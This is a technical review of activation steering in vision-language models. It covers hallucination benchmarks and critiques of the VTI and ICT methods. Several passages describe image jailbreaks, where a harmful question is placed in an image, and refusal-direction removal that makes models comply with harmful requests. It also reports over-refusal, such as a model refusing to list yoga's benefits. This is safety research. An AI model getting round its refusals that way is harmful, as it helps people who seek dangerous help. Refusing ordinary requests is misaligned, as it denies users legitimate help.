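# Activation steering of vision-language models against hallucination and image jailbreaks

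## How vision-language models work and what steering does to them

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. It can caption a photograph, read a receipt or answer a question about a chart. Such models have two well-known faults. They mention things that are not in the picture, and they sometimes comply with a harmful request that comes with an image when they would refuse the same request in plain text. Activation steering is a way to reduce both faults without retraining. At every stage of its computation, the model represents each piece of its input as a vector of numbers, called an activation. Steering adds another vector to some of these activations while the model runs. This doesn't change the model's weights, so removing the added vector restores the original model.

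### From image to answer

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a model with the usual three parts: a vision encoder, a projection and a language model. The encoder, an existing network called CLIP, divides the image into a grid of patches and returns a set of feature vectors Z, one per patch. The language model cannot use these vectors directly because they are in the encoder's own coordinate system. The projection, a matrix W, maps them to visual tokens H = W·Z, which have the same length as the vectors that represent words in the language model.

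LLaVA-1.5, the next version, replaced the matrix with a small neural network (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). An image of 336 × 336 pixels becomes a 24 × 24 grid, which makes 576 visual tokens (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026). A ten-word question adds far fewer. The language model then processes the visual and text tokens as one sequence. In Qwen 2.5 VL, another model of this kind, the image vectors enter the context "like the embedding of any other token" (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026).

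The sequence passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). In each layer, every token's activation x receives two additions. Attention brings in information from the tokens that came before, and a small feed-forward network then computes something from the result:

x_next = x + (attention output) + (feed-forward output)

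Steering usually edits this running sum. Each layer adds to the sum rather than replacing it, so a vector inserted at layer 12 stays in the sum, and every later layer computes with it.

After the last layer, the model turns the activation of the final token into a probability for every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to these probabilities. The model adds the chosen token to the input and repeats the process. Once a caption mentions a bench, the model therefore generates the rest of the caption with that mention in its context.

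Newer models keep the three parts but feed image features into the language model at more than one point. The model in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) compresses each 2 × 2 block of image features into one visual token. It also adds features from three intermediate levels of the encoder to the activations in the first three language-model layers. The 8-billion-parameter version has 36 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, according to *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026).

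Which of these entrances most affects the answer depends on the model. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) recoloured one object in a photograph, sent the altered version to either the ordinary entrance or the deeper ones, and sent the original to the rest. They then asked the model for the object's colour. In two sizes of Qwen3-VL, recolouring at the ordinary entrance changed 65–74% of the answers, and recolouring at the deeper entrances changed none. In DeepStack, the earlier model whose design Qwen3-VL adapts, the figures were 5% at the ordinary entrance and 63% at the deeper ones. A layer or token position that works for steering in one model may therefore not work in another, even if their designs are similar.

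### Invented objects and image jailbreaks

Object hallucination means mentioning or affirming an object that is not in the image. In one example from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), a captioning model wrote that a woman on her phone was sitting on a bench, though the photograph shows no bench. In another, a model captioning a plate of broccoli added a fork. A model given only the preceding words also predicted the fork, while one given only the image did not.

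Word habits of this sort persisted after the move to large language models. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested four models on MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects. About half of the objects that the models invented were among the ten most frequent in the collection. For pictures with a dining table, more than half of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with one. If habit is overriding the visual evidence, that evidence may still be present in the activations, and researchers hope that steering can restore its influence. Steering cannot recover an object that the encoder never registered.

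An image jailbreak is an input whose image leads a model to comply with a harmful request that it should refuse. For example, a model might refuse when a user types a question about how to forge a prescription, but answer when the user uploads an image containing the same question and types "answer the question in the image".

Safety training fails to cover such a simple change because suitable data is scarce, according to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026). Language models learn to refuse from training on harmful text, but harmful images paired with requests are much harder to collect. Vision-language models therefore get little safety training of their own and mostly inherit their safety from the language model inside them.

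LLaVA's training illustrates the gap. In the first stage, Liu and colleagues trained only the projection, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions. In the second, they trained the projection and the language model together on 158,000 examples consisting of conversations about a picture, detailed descriptions and reasoning questions. None of these categories is about refusing. The language model had learned to refuse when harmful sentences produced certain activations, but nothing in the later training required a harmful picture to produce similar ones. The second stage also changed the language model's weights, and D'Incà and colleagues list narrow fine-tuning as a known way to weaken safety training.

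### The steering vector

To build a steering vector, one starts from contrast pairs: two inputs that differ mainly in the property of interest. For hallucination, a pair might be one photograph with a true caption and the same photograph with a caption that names an absent object. Run the model on both and record the activation at the same layer each time, usually at the last token, since attention there has access to everything earlier. Call the two activations h⁺ and h⁻. Their difference contains the property, but it also contains accidents of this particular pair, such as which object the false caption names. Averaging over N pairs gives

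v = (1/N) · Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Differences that vary from pair to pair tend to cancel, while differences common to all the pairs remain, including unwanted ones. For example, if the true captions are always shorter than the false ones, v will partly represent brevity.

The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so strict pairs are not necessary. The refusal direction, for instance, is the mean activation on refused requests minus the mean on accepted ones. Without strict pairs, however, any systematic difference between the two sets, in topic or phrasing, also enters the vector.

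Some methods instead take the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. Ordinary principal component analysis starts by subtracting the mean, which would remove the shared direction these methods are trying to find. For behaviours such as honesty, *Representation Engineering* (2023) first flips the sign of every other difference, so that the mean is near zero and the shared direction has the largest variation. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so a few labelled examples are needed to determine which end corresponds to the behaviour.

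Steering itself is one line:

h′ = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. A two-dimensional example shows what happens. Let the activations for the wanted behaviour average (3, 1) and those for the unwanted behaviour (1, 1). The difference is v = (2, 0). Now a new input produces h = (1, 4). With α = 0.5 the steered activation is

(1, 4) + 0.5 · (2, 0) = (2, 4)

The first coordinate, where the two behaviours differ, moves halfway from the unwanted mean to the wanted one, while the second, which may encode what the picture shows, stays the same. A real activation has thousands of coordinates, and v is rarely limited to those that encode the behaviour, so a push along v usually disturbs other information too.

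One can also remove a direction altogether. Scale v to length 1 and call the result u. Then subtract from h whatever part of it lies along u:

h′ = h − (u·h)u

In the example, u = (1, 0), so u·h = 1 and removal turns (1, 4) into (0, 4). Steering with α = −0.5 happens to give the same result for this input. For h = (3, 1), however, the same steering gives (2, 1), while removal gives (0, 1). The results differ because steering shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas removal subtracts each activation's entire component along u. After removal, both behaviours have the mean (0, 1), so later layers can no longer use this direction to distinguish them. Removal does not return the model to either of its ordinary states, because the unwanted behaviour originally had a first coordinate of 1, not 0.

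Plain addition ignores how much of the behaviour is already present, a weakness that *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes. An activation already at (3, 1) gets the same push as one at (1, 1) and lands at (4, 1), past the average of the examples that defined the behaviour. Methods that vary the strength or the vector with the input are meant to address this.

### Origins in text-only models

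Researchers developed these tools on language models without vision. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, used a single pair of prompts. They subtracted a model's activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and steered with the difference, and the model continued an angry opening line affectionately. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) looked for a direction associated with factually correct statements and shifted selected attention heads along it. In the same year, *Representation Engineering* applied principal components to honesty and other concepts. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023, often cited as Rimsky et al.), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair with hundreds of multiple-choice questions, each paired with an answer that shows a behaviour and one that shows its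 opposite. They steered both hallucination and refusal, which later work on images also targets. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, subtracting a hallucination vector lowered the average probability of the hallucinated answer from 0.54 to 0.42, and adding a refusal vector raised the probability of the refusing answer from 0.78 to 0.86. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, then found one refusal direction in each of 13 chat models. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, so the single direction now looks like a simplification. Steering along any of the 11, however,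 leads to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

The formula leaves open the layer, the token positions and the strength, all of which matter. When Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL towards the topic of weddings, the effect peaked at layer 6, where over 90% of the completions mentioned weddings, against about 2% without steering. Panickssery and colleagues got the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and found that large multipliers degraded the text. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate vector for every layer and for several token positions, and chose among them using validation data.

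Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, points out that editing activations at the last token of the prompt is a different intervention from editing them at each new token as the model writes. An edit to the prompt affects later words only through attention to the edited position. Huang also recommends comparing a steering vector with random vectors of the same size, because any large enough change to the activations will alter what a model writes. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) includes such a control.

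Finding good settings can take many trial runs, but using the finished vector adds almost no computation. Contrastive decoding needs extra computation at every word because it chooses words by comparing the model's predictions for the real input with those for a damaged version.

### Measuring hallucination

POPE, the benchmark that Li, Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests for hallucination with yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" For each image, three questions name objects that are present and three name objects that are absent. The benchmark has three levels of difficulty, which differ in the absent objects they use: any absent object in the random setting, objects that are frequent in the dataset in the popular setting, and objects that often occur together with those in the image in the adversarial setting. The complete benchmark uses 500 images from each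 of three datasets and contains 27,000 questions, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025).

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of correct answers. Since half of the correct answers are "yes", a model that says "yes" every time gets 50%. Early models came close to doing that. In the adversarial setting, LLaVA answered "yes" to 99.1% of the questions and reached an accuracy of 50.8%. Accuracy should therefore be reported with the share of "yes" answers. A vector that merely makes "no" more likely would raise such a model's accuracy without improving its use of the image. Li and colleagues chose F1 as the main score, which combines precision (how many of the "yes" answers are right) with recall (how many of the present objects get a "yes"). F1 favors models that overuse "yes", because answering "yes" every time gives an F1 of 66.7%.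 InstructBLIP, the best model in that first test, fell from 88.7% accuracy in the random setting to 74.4% in the adversarial one.

CHAIR, from Rohrbach and colleagues, scores a model's free-form captions. It uses a list of synonyms to find mentions of 80 MSCOCO object types in each caption, then compares them with the objects in the picture. CHAIR_I is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the picture, and CHAIR_S is the share of captions that mention at least one such object. Lower is better for both. Many papers also report recall, the share of objects in the picture that the caption mentions.

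Take a made-up picture that contains a dog, a couch and a book, and two possible captions for it:

| Caption | Objects counted | CHAIR_I | CHAIR_S | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog lies on a couch next to a book and a remote. | dog, couch, book, remote (invented) | 1 of 4 = 25% | 100% | 3 of 3 = 100% |
| A dog lies on a couch. | dog, couch | 0% | 0% | 2 of 3 = 67% |

The short caption gets a perfect CHAIR score because it leaves things out. The missing book lowers only its recall. CHAIR_S is especially sensitive to length because a single invented object makes the whole caption count as hallucinated, and each additional object mentioned could be invented. A caption with one invented object scores the same as a caption with five.

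Caption length can change CHAIR scores substantially. Li and colleagues gave LLaVA two instructions that mean almost the same thing, one asking for a short caption and one for a brief description. The average length rose from 64 to 91 words, and CHAIR_S rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. Other factors also matter, since MiniGPT-4 averaged 116 words under the second instruction and scored 31.5%. Still, a lower CHAIR score after steering means little unless we also know how length and recall changed, especially if the steering vector partly encodes brevity from its contrast pairs.

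CHAIR also misses objects outside its 80 categories. If the long caption had invented a lamp instead of a remote, it would have scored zero. *ALOHa* (2024) proposes a replacement that uses a language model to compare the objects, and gives an example of a caption in which CHAIR missed an invented baseball player and bat. Neither POPE nor CHAIR tests colours, numbers or positions. MMHal-Bench tests some of these with eight types of question, including counting and spatial relations. *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to grade the answers for hallucination and informativeness.

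### Measuring safety

The basic measure for jailbreaks is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Another model usually judges the answers, and the rate depends heavily on the set-up. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the attack success rate was 22.6% with the model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 79.9% without it.

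The refusal rate is the share of answers that decline the request. Most papers find refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which is easy but crude. Steering too strongly can make a model write gibberish, which counts neither as a refusal nor as a successful attack because it contains no apology and no harmful instructions. The attack success rate can therefore be low even when steering has broken the model.

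A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, but it is useless. D'Incà and colleagues therefore measure the refusal rate on both unsafe inputs, where it should approach 100%, and safe inputs, where it should approach zero. Refusing safe inputs is called over-refusal.

Utility is the model's score on ordinary tasks, and steering should not lower it. D'Incà and colleagues measure it as accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images. Measuring utility can reveal damage that the refusal rates don't measure, such as when a model still answers every harmless question but gets more of them wrong.

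## Visual and Textual Intervention: one vector for the image encoder and one for the language model

The methods described so far edit only the language model. Visual and Textual Intervention (VTI), which Sheng Liu and colleagues at Stanford University published in October 2024, also edits the vision encoder. One vector is meant to make the image features steadier, and the other to move the language model away from the state associated with inventing objects. VTI computes both vectors from a few dozen images and reuses them unchanged for every later image and question. The revised version, *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (Liu, Ye and Zou, ICLR 2025), has the same main results and some further experiments. Several groups have since run VTI as a baseline for their own methods, and their results differ from the original ones.

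### Unstable image features

Light noise does not change what a photograph shows, so it should hardly change the vision encoder's features. To test this, Liu and colleagues made 50 copies of each image, disturbed them with random noise or by masking random patches, and measured how much each feature varied across the copies. Most features barely changed, but about 15% varied strongly.

Developers train the image encoder and the language model separately and fine-tune them together only briefly, so the language model may react to meaningless fluctuations in the encoder's features. For example, a small change in the features for a patch of tablecloth might make "fork" the most probable next word.

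To connect instability with hallucination, Liu and colleagues gave the language model features averaged over many disturbed copies of an image. CHAIR_S fell, and fell further as they averaged more copies. Noise without averaging raised CHAIR_S, so the noise itself did not help. Averaging steadies the features because independent fluctuations cancel, so the mean of 50 fluctuations has a fiftieth of the variance of a single one.

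This is better evidence than a correlation, because Liu and colleagues changed the features and observed what happened to the captions. But they changed all of the features, not just the unstable 15%, and they did not check whether images with many unstable features get worse captions. Averaging also blurs detail as well as steadying the features, and a model that receives a blurrier picture may simply mention fewer objects. Caption lengths and recall would help to rule this out, but Liu and colleagues report neither for this experiment.

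*SHIELD* (2025) offers some independent support for the idea that unstable image features can cause hallucinations. In its experiments, small image perturbations, chosen over a few steps to cause errors, sharply lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on POPE. It is still unclear how many hallucinations on ordinary, unperturbed photographs have this cause.

### Building the visual vector

One could average features for every new image, but that would take dozens of encoder runs each time and would lose information. When Liu and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on averaged features to recognise what an image shows, it reached an accuracy of only about 62%. VTI therefore measures the effect of averaging once, on a few example images, and adds that effect to every new image as a fixed vector:

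1. Take an image and make 50 copies, each with a different random set of patches masked.
2. Run the copies through the encoder. At every layer and every position in the image grid, average the 50 activations to get h̄.
3. Subtract the activation h of the intact image: Δ = h̄ − h.
4. Repeat this for 50 images and take the first principal direction of the 50 differences, d_vision. This should discard whatever is specific to one image and keep what averaging does to all of them.
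5. For a new image, add the result at every layer and position of the encoder: h′ = h + α · d_vision.

The "visual vector" is a set of vectors, one for each position at each layer. At a given layer, the top-left patch always gets the same vector added to it, whatever the patch shows. Computing these vectors from 50 images takes 50 × 51 = 2,550 encoder runs. After that, steering only requires adding the vectors.

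The experiments on instability used mask ratios of 0.1 and 0.3, but the vector is computed with a ratio of 0.99. Taken literally, that leaves about six of LLaVA-1.5's 576 patches visible in each copy, and all 50 copies together would show only about 40% of the patches. The average of such copies contains little of the original photograph, so Δ points from the features of a full image towards those of a nearly blank one. The vector may therefore work partly by weakening faint visual signals rather than by steadying them. Liu and colleagues do not compare mask ratios, so their results do not show how much each mechanism contributes.

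### Building the textual vector

The textual vector comes from contrast pairs of a true and a false caption for the same image. To produce the false caption, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for objects that often appear with those in the true caption. They then had LLaVA-1.5 write a new description around one word from that list and one from a list of "uncertain objects". The vector, d_text, is the first principal direction of the differences between the last-token activations for the true captions and those for the false ones. Each layer of the language model has its own d_text, which VTI adds with strength β. These shifts accumulate, so if the vectors of neighbouring layers point in similar directions, even a modest β produces a large total shift by the last of LLaVA-1.5's 32 layers.

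In the one pair that Liu and colleagues print, the image shows a young man sitting on luggage in a train or bus. The false caption gives another passenger a water bottle and adds that it is uncertain why someone is smiling. It has 79 words, and the true caption has 132. The captions therefore differ in length and tone as well as in truth, and if other pairs differ in the same way, the vector would reflect those differences too. This is more of a concern at the last token, where the model is about to stop writing. If the true captions are usually longer and more complete, the vector could partly represent "this description is finished", and adding it would make the model stop earlier. A single pair cannot establish this, but one of the later reruns found that VTI does make captions end earlier.

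VTI reduces hallucinations considerably more when it uses principal directions instead of plain averages. On MMHal-Bench, Liu and colleagues found hallucinations in 61.5% of LLaVA-1.5's answers without steering, 58.0% with plain averages, and 51.0% with principal directions. Using three principal directions instead of one gave the same result.

### Results on the original models

For CHAIR, Liu and colleagues asked the models to describe each of 500 MSCOCO photographs in detail. The models generated the descriptions with beam search, which follows several candidate continuations at once and keeps the most probable ones.

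| Model | Steering | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Recall | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | none | 51.0 | 15.2 | 75.2 | 102.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | visual only | 43.2 | 12.7 | 78.6 | 93.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | textual only | 41.0 | 12.9 | 78.3 | 92.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | both | 35.8 | 11.1 | 76.8 | 93.8 |
| InstructBLIP | none | 54.0 | 18.1 | 71.1 | 115.3 |
| InstructBLIP | visual only | 49.1 | 12.1 | 72.5 | 104.2 |
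| InstructBLIP | textual only | 48.7 | 14.2 | 72.1 | 98.7 |
| InstructBLIP | both | 43.4 | 11.8 | 70.1 | 105.8 |

In LLaVA-1.5, using both vectors reduces the number of captions with an invented object from 255 to 179 out of 500. The captions become about 8% shorter, but recall rises slightly, so they do not omit more real objects overall. Length also cannot explain the improvement over the visual vector alone, which produces captions of about the same length but a CHAIR_S 7.4 points higher. InstructBLIP improves less and loses one point of recall.

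VTI raises accuracy on POPE, averaged over the three settings, from 79.8% to 86.5% for LLaVA-1.5, from 76.3% to 81.8% for InstructBLIP and from 83.5% to 85.2% for Qwen-VL. It also outperforms the decoding methods VCD and OPERA in this comparison, though the size of these gains depends on a rather low unsteered baseline.

The gains reflect different changes in different models. In the random setting, steering lowers the rate at which LLaVA-1.5 answers "yes" about an absent object from about 10% to 5%. For Qwen-VL, it raises this rate from 3% to 5% in the random setting and from 3% to 7% in the popular one. These rates follow from the precision and recall that Liu and colleagues report. Unsteered Qwen-VL is overcautious and misses more than a quarter of the objects that are present. Steering makes it answer "yes" more often, and most of the additional "yes" answers are correct, so accuracy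 improves. But if object hallucination includes affirming an absent object, steered Qwen-VL hallucinates more than before. Recall in the random setting rises by about seven points for both models, so the more consistent effect of VTI on this test is that models recognise more of the objects that are present.

On MMHal-Bench, GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6, and a grade below 3 means the answer contains a hallucination. With VTI, LLaVA-1.5's mean grade rises from 1.99 to 2.90 and its hallucination rate falls from 0.62 to 0.51. The mean grade rises in all eight categories, for instance from 2.58 to 3.75 for attributes such as colour and from 1.67 to 2.42 for counting. However, the benchmark has only 96 questions, twelve per category, so the lower hallucination rate amounts to about ten fewer answers with hallucinations.

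### What each vector seems to do

Liu and colleagues tested whether the visual vector makes the features more stable. They distorted images in five ways (masking, blur, noise, brightness changes and elastic distortion) and measured the variance of the features over 100 distorted copies. The variance was lower with the visual vector for all five types of distortion, including the four that they had not used to build it.

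Adding the same fixed vector to all copies of an image shifts them equally and leaves the variance between them unchanged, so the later layers must produce the reduction in variance. Normalisation is a likely cause, because each layer rescales an activation to a standard size before computing with it. Suppose an activation has length 10 and fluctuates by 1, or 10% of its length. Adding a vector of length 10 at a right angle to it increases the length to about 14, so the same fluctuation is now only about 7%. Real differences between images would shrink in the same way, so lower variance alone does not prove that the features are better.

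If steering had erased the differences between images, the linear classifier would have had trouble telling them apart. Its accuracy hardly fell under visual steering, in contrast to the 62% with averaged features. A serious loss of information is therefore unlikely, at least for the main content of an image. Small background objects, which captions often get wrong, are a harder test.

Liu and colleagues found that steering with the textual vector shifted the attention of generated words away from other text and toward the visual tokens. This fits the idea that hallucinations come from learned word patterns and that the vector restores the influence of the image.

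More attention to the image does not help with every error. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of invented object by masking the image regions that received the most attention when the model wrote the object's name, then having the model write the caption again. If the object disappears, the model had misread an uncertain region, and if it remains, the context had suggested it. Greater attention to the image might correct an object that the context suggested, but it could make a misreading worse. Steadier features might help with misreadings. On this account the two vectors would complement each other, and Liu and colleagues do find that the visual vector does better on attributes and comparisons, and the textual one on counting and on questions about absent objects.

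Liu and colleagues' own test of different steering strengths makes it less clear that the two vectors are complementary. They measured CHAIR_S in LLaVA-1.5 for 16 combinations of the strengths α and β. It was 35.2% with both at 0.5, and 35.2% or 39.6% with one vector at 0.8 and the other off, depending on which was on. Using more of one vector thus worked about as well as adding the other. Some of the combined method's advantage may come from the larger total amount of steering. A comparison at equal caption length and recall could test this.

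### Choosing the strengths

With both strengths at 0.8, CHAIR_S dropped to 21.8%, compared with 35.8% in the main result. Liu and colleagues used 0.4 for both in the CHAIR experiment to keep the captions similar in length. This sensible restriction implies that stronger steering shortens the captions. The scores for the 16 combinations of strengths come without caption lengths or recall, so it is unclear how much of the drop to 21.8% reflects better accuracy rather than captions that are shorter or omit real objects.

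Liu and colleagues chose the strengths by a grid search over ten values for each vector, or 100 combinations. They do not mention a separate set of images for this search. If they chose the best setting on the test images, the reported gains are somewhat too high. The best setting also varied with the task. On MMHal-Bench they used 0.9 for both vectors, more than twice as much as for captions. They emphasise that the vectors are the same for all tasks, but a user still has to find suitable strengths for each task.

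Anyone repeating the experiments will also find some inconsistencies in the paper. The 2024 version gives the strengths for CHAIR as 0.2 and 0.4, and the 2025 version gives them as 0.4 and 0.4 but reports identical results. The number of example images is 50 in most places and 80 in one. The appendix limits captions to 64 tokens, but their mean length is over 90, so the limit of 512 given with the results must be the correct one. The unsteered model has a CHAIR_S of 51.0% in the main results and 57.4% in the test of strengths, an unexplained gap of 6.4 points that is more than a third of the main effect.

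### Reruns by other groups

Some later papers' results for VTI probably come from the original paper's tables rather than new runs, so they add no independent evidence. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the same CHAIR_S scores as the original, 51.0 unsteered and 35.8 with VTI. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Where It Matters*, list a different unsteered score of 46.0, but their three CHAIR figures for VTI match the original exactly.

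Two other groups obtained new figures for VTI while testing it against their own methods, so neither had much reason to tune it well. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 images. *REVIS* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) included two newer models but captioned only 100 images. Both used greedy decoding. In the table, the first number in each cell is without steering and the second is with VTI.

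| Rerun | Model | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Recall | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | 48.8 → 40.7 | 13.4 → 12.0 | 77.7 → 75.1 | 98.7 → 80.3 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Qwen-VL | 38.7 → 31.4 | 14.3 → 9.3 | 72.7 → 72.3 | 82.4 → 70.1 |
| Wu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | 54 → 35 | 15.8 → 15.6 | – | – |
| Wu and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT | 30 → 29 | 7.5 → 6.1 | – | – |
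| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL | 31 → 35 | 8.1 → 7.5 | – | – |

On the older models, VTI still lowers CHAIR_S. But in the rerun by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5's captions became 19% shorter, compared with 8% in the original, and recall fell instead of rising. To find out why, they fed the model a fixed caption word by word and compared the score of the end-of-text token with that of the best alternative at each step. VTI raised the end-of-text token's score relative to the alternative at every step, which makes the model more likely to stop.

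Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that VTI reduces hallucination by ending captions early rather than by correcting them. This is plausible for LLaVA-1.5. The figures from Wu and colleagues also support it, since CHAIR_S fell by 19 points while CHAIR_I hardly changed. One would expect this if the captions mentioned fewer objects but the same share of them were invented. For Qwen-VL the conclusion is too strong, because CHAIR_I fell by a third while recall stayed almost the same. Early stopping could produce that result only if the missing endings had contained mostly invented objects.

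Results on AMBER, another benchmark for image descriptions, suggest that VTI brings a real improvement but makes descriptions less complete. AMBER measures coverage, the share of an image's labelled objects that a description mentions. When Zhang, Li and colleagues tested VTI on LLaVA-1.5, the share of descriptions with hallucinations fell from 36.4% to 27.0%, and coverage fell from 50.3% to 47.2%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found almost the same, with hallucinations falling from 36.4% to 28.1% and coverage from 50.9% to 47.6%.

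The newer models benefit much less. In LLaVA-NeXT, CHAIR_S went from 30% to 29%. In Qwen2.5-VL, it fell from 14% to 9% when Wu and colleagues limited captions to 64 tokens, but rose from 31% to 35% with a limit of 512. With 100 images, a difference of four or five captions could easily be due to chance, so these figures show neither a clear benefit nor clear harm.

The damage to utility is harder to dismiss. Wu and colleagues tested VTI on MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions that require several skills at once, such as reading text in an image and drawing on general knowledge. VTI lowered Qwen2.5-VL's overall score from 70.2 to 56.4. Its knowledge score fell from 58.6 to 39.9 and its text generation score from 59.0 to 37.8, while its mathematics score rose from 72.7 to 76.9. The older LLaVA-1.5 lost three points overall, and LLaVA-NeXT lost three and a half. Liu and colleagues tested the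 steered models only on hallucination benchmarks, so they could not have noticed such a loss.

Part of the damage may be due to Wu and colleagues' implementation. They describe the textual vector as a plain average of the differences, which did worse in the original experiments. The right steering strengths may also be lower for Qwen2.5-VL than for LLaVA-1.5. Still, the result is consistent with VTI's design, which applies the same push at every layer and every token whether or not the model is about to make a mistake. Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to the vector itself, which they think mixes truthfulness with other things the model needs for reasoning.

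*Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods like VTI, which keep steering while the model writes, also cannot undo an error already in the text. In the paper's measurements of VISTA, another method of this type, hallucinations became rarer, but a larger share of the remaining ones followed from an earlier one.

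Much of the steering is also unnecessary. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared the probability of each token in an answer with and without the image. For most tokens it was nearly the same, and a small fraction accounted for most of the difference. Steering every token with the same strength therefore mostly affects words that hardly depend on the image. When they used the same vector but steered LLaVA-1.5 strongly at the words that name objects and weakly elsewhere, the other words changed much less. The experiment used human labels to identify the important words. New images don't come with such labels, so a practical method has to find these words from the model's own activations or predictions.

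## Vectors that change with the input: Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering and Learning to Steer

VTI adds the same vectors whether a user asks about the colour of a bus, the number of people at a table or the presence of a fork. This makes sense if true answers differ from false ones in roughly the same direction for all these questions. If the direction varies by question, a vector averaged over many questions may not work well for any of them.

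If five kinds of question each have their own steering vector of length 1, and the five vectors are at right angles to one another, their average has a component of only 0.2 along each. Steering with this average gives a question of the first kind a fifth of the push it needs, plus a push of 0.4 in directions that belong to the other four kinds. A higher steering strength increases both.

On some tasks, real models come close to this. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *MAST*, compared LLaVA-1.5's activations for correct and incorrect answers on four visual tasks, and divided each task's examples into five clusters. The average cosine similarity between the clusters' directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle, was 0.03 for questions about distance, 0.06 for depth, 0.22 for spatial relations and 0.36 for counting. But each direction comes from a single representative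 example, so some of the disagreement may be due to quirks of that example, which averaging is supposed to remove. Low similarities alone also don't prove that a fixed vector must fail.

### ICT: steering single attention heads

The attention step in each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each gathering its own information from earlier tokens. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has 32 heads per layer, or 1,024 in all. A layer joins the outputs of its heads, multiplies them by a matrix and adds the result to the running sum. Steering can therefore edit one head's output without editing the others.

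In November 2024, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ICT*, used damaged images to find out which heads carry visual information:

1. Take 1,500 POPE questions whose answer is "yes". Show the model the image with the question "What is it in the image?" and the object's name as the answer.
2. Do the same with a copy of the image covered in noise.
3. For every head, average the difference between the two last-token activations. This gives one vector S per head.
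4. For every head, train a small classifier to tell the clean inputs from the noised ones, and keep the K heads whose classifiers are most accurate.
5. When the model runs, add αS to the outputs of those heads.

A second set of vectors comes from images in which only the named object, located by the object detector Grounding DINO, is noised. The heads that best detected whole-image noise were mostly in early layers, such as 4 and 10, and those that best detected object noise were in later ones, such as 20 and 22.

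With both sets of vectors, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE questions about GQA, a photograph collection, rose from 79.0% to 85.3%. GQA is a better test than MSCOCO because the 1,500 questions used to compute the vectors are also part of the MSCOCO test. The baseline is a problem, though, because Chen, Zhang and colleagues used sampling for the unsteered model, which sometimes selects an answer to which the model assigns a lower probability. In the random setting on MSCOCO, their unsteered LLaVA-1.5 scored 83.3% and the steered one 90.1%. Chen, Cai and colleagues got 88.8% in the same setting without steering. Different prompts may contribute to the gap between the two unsteered scores, but a large part of ICT's apparent gain could come from how the output words are selected.

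A similar doubt applies to a transfer experiment, in which Chen, Zhang and colleagues added the vectors from LLaVA-1.5 to Qwen-VL, whose accuracy on GQA rose by 4.6 points on average. They conclude that the vectors represent something universal. However, the two models contain different language models, and there is no reason to expect their coordinates to match, so a vector from one should be close to an arbitrary direction in the other. The experiment had no control using a random vector of the same size, so much of the gain may have little to do with the vector's direction.

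### A database of truthfulness vectors

ICT uses the same vectors for every question. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, by Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), also steers single heads, but its method, DMAS, combines a truthfulness vector selected according to the question with a fixed perception vector.

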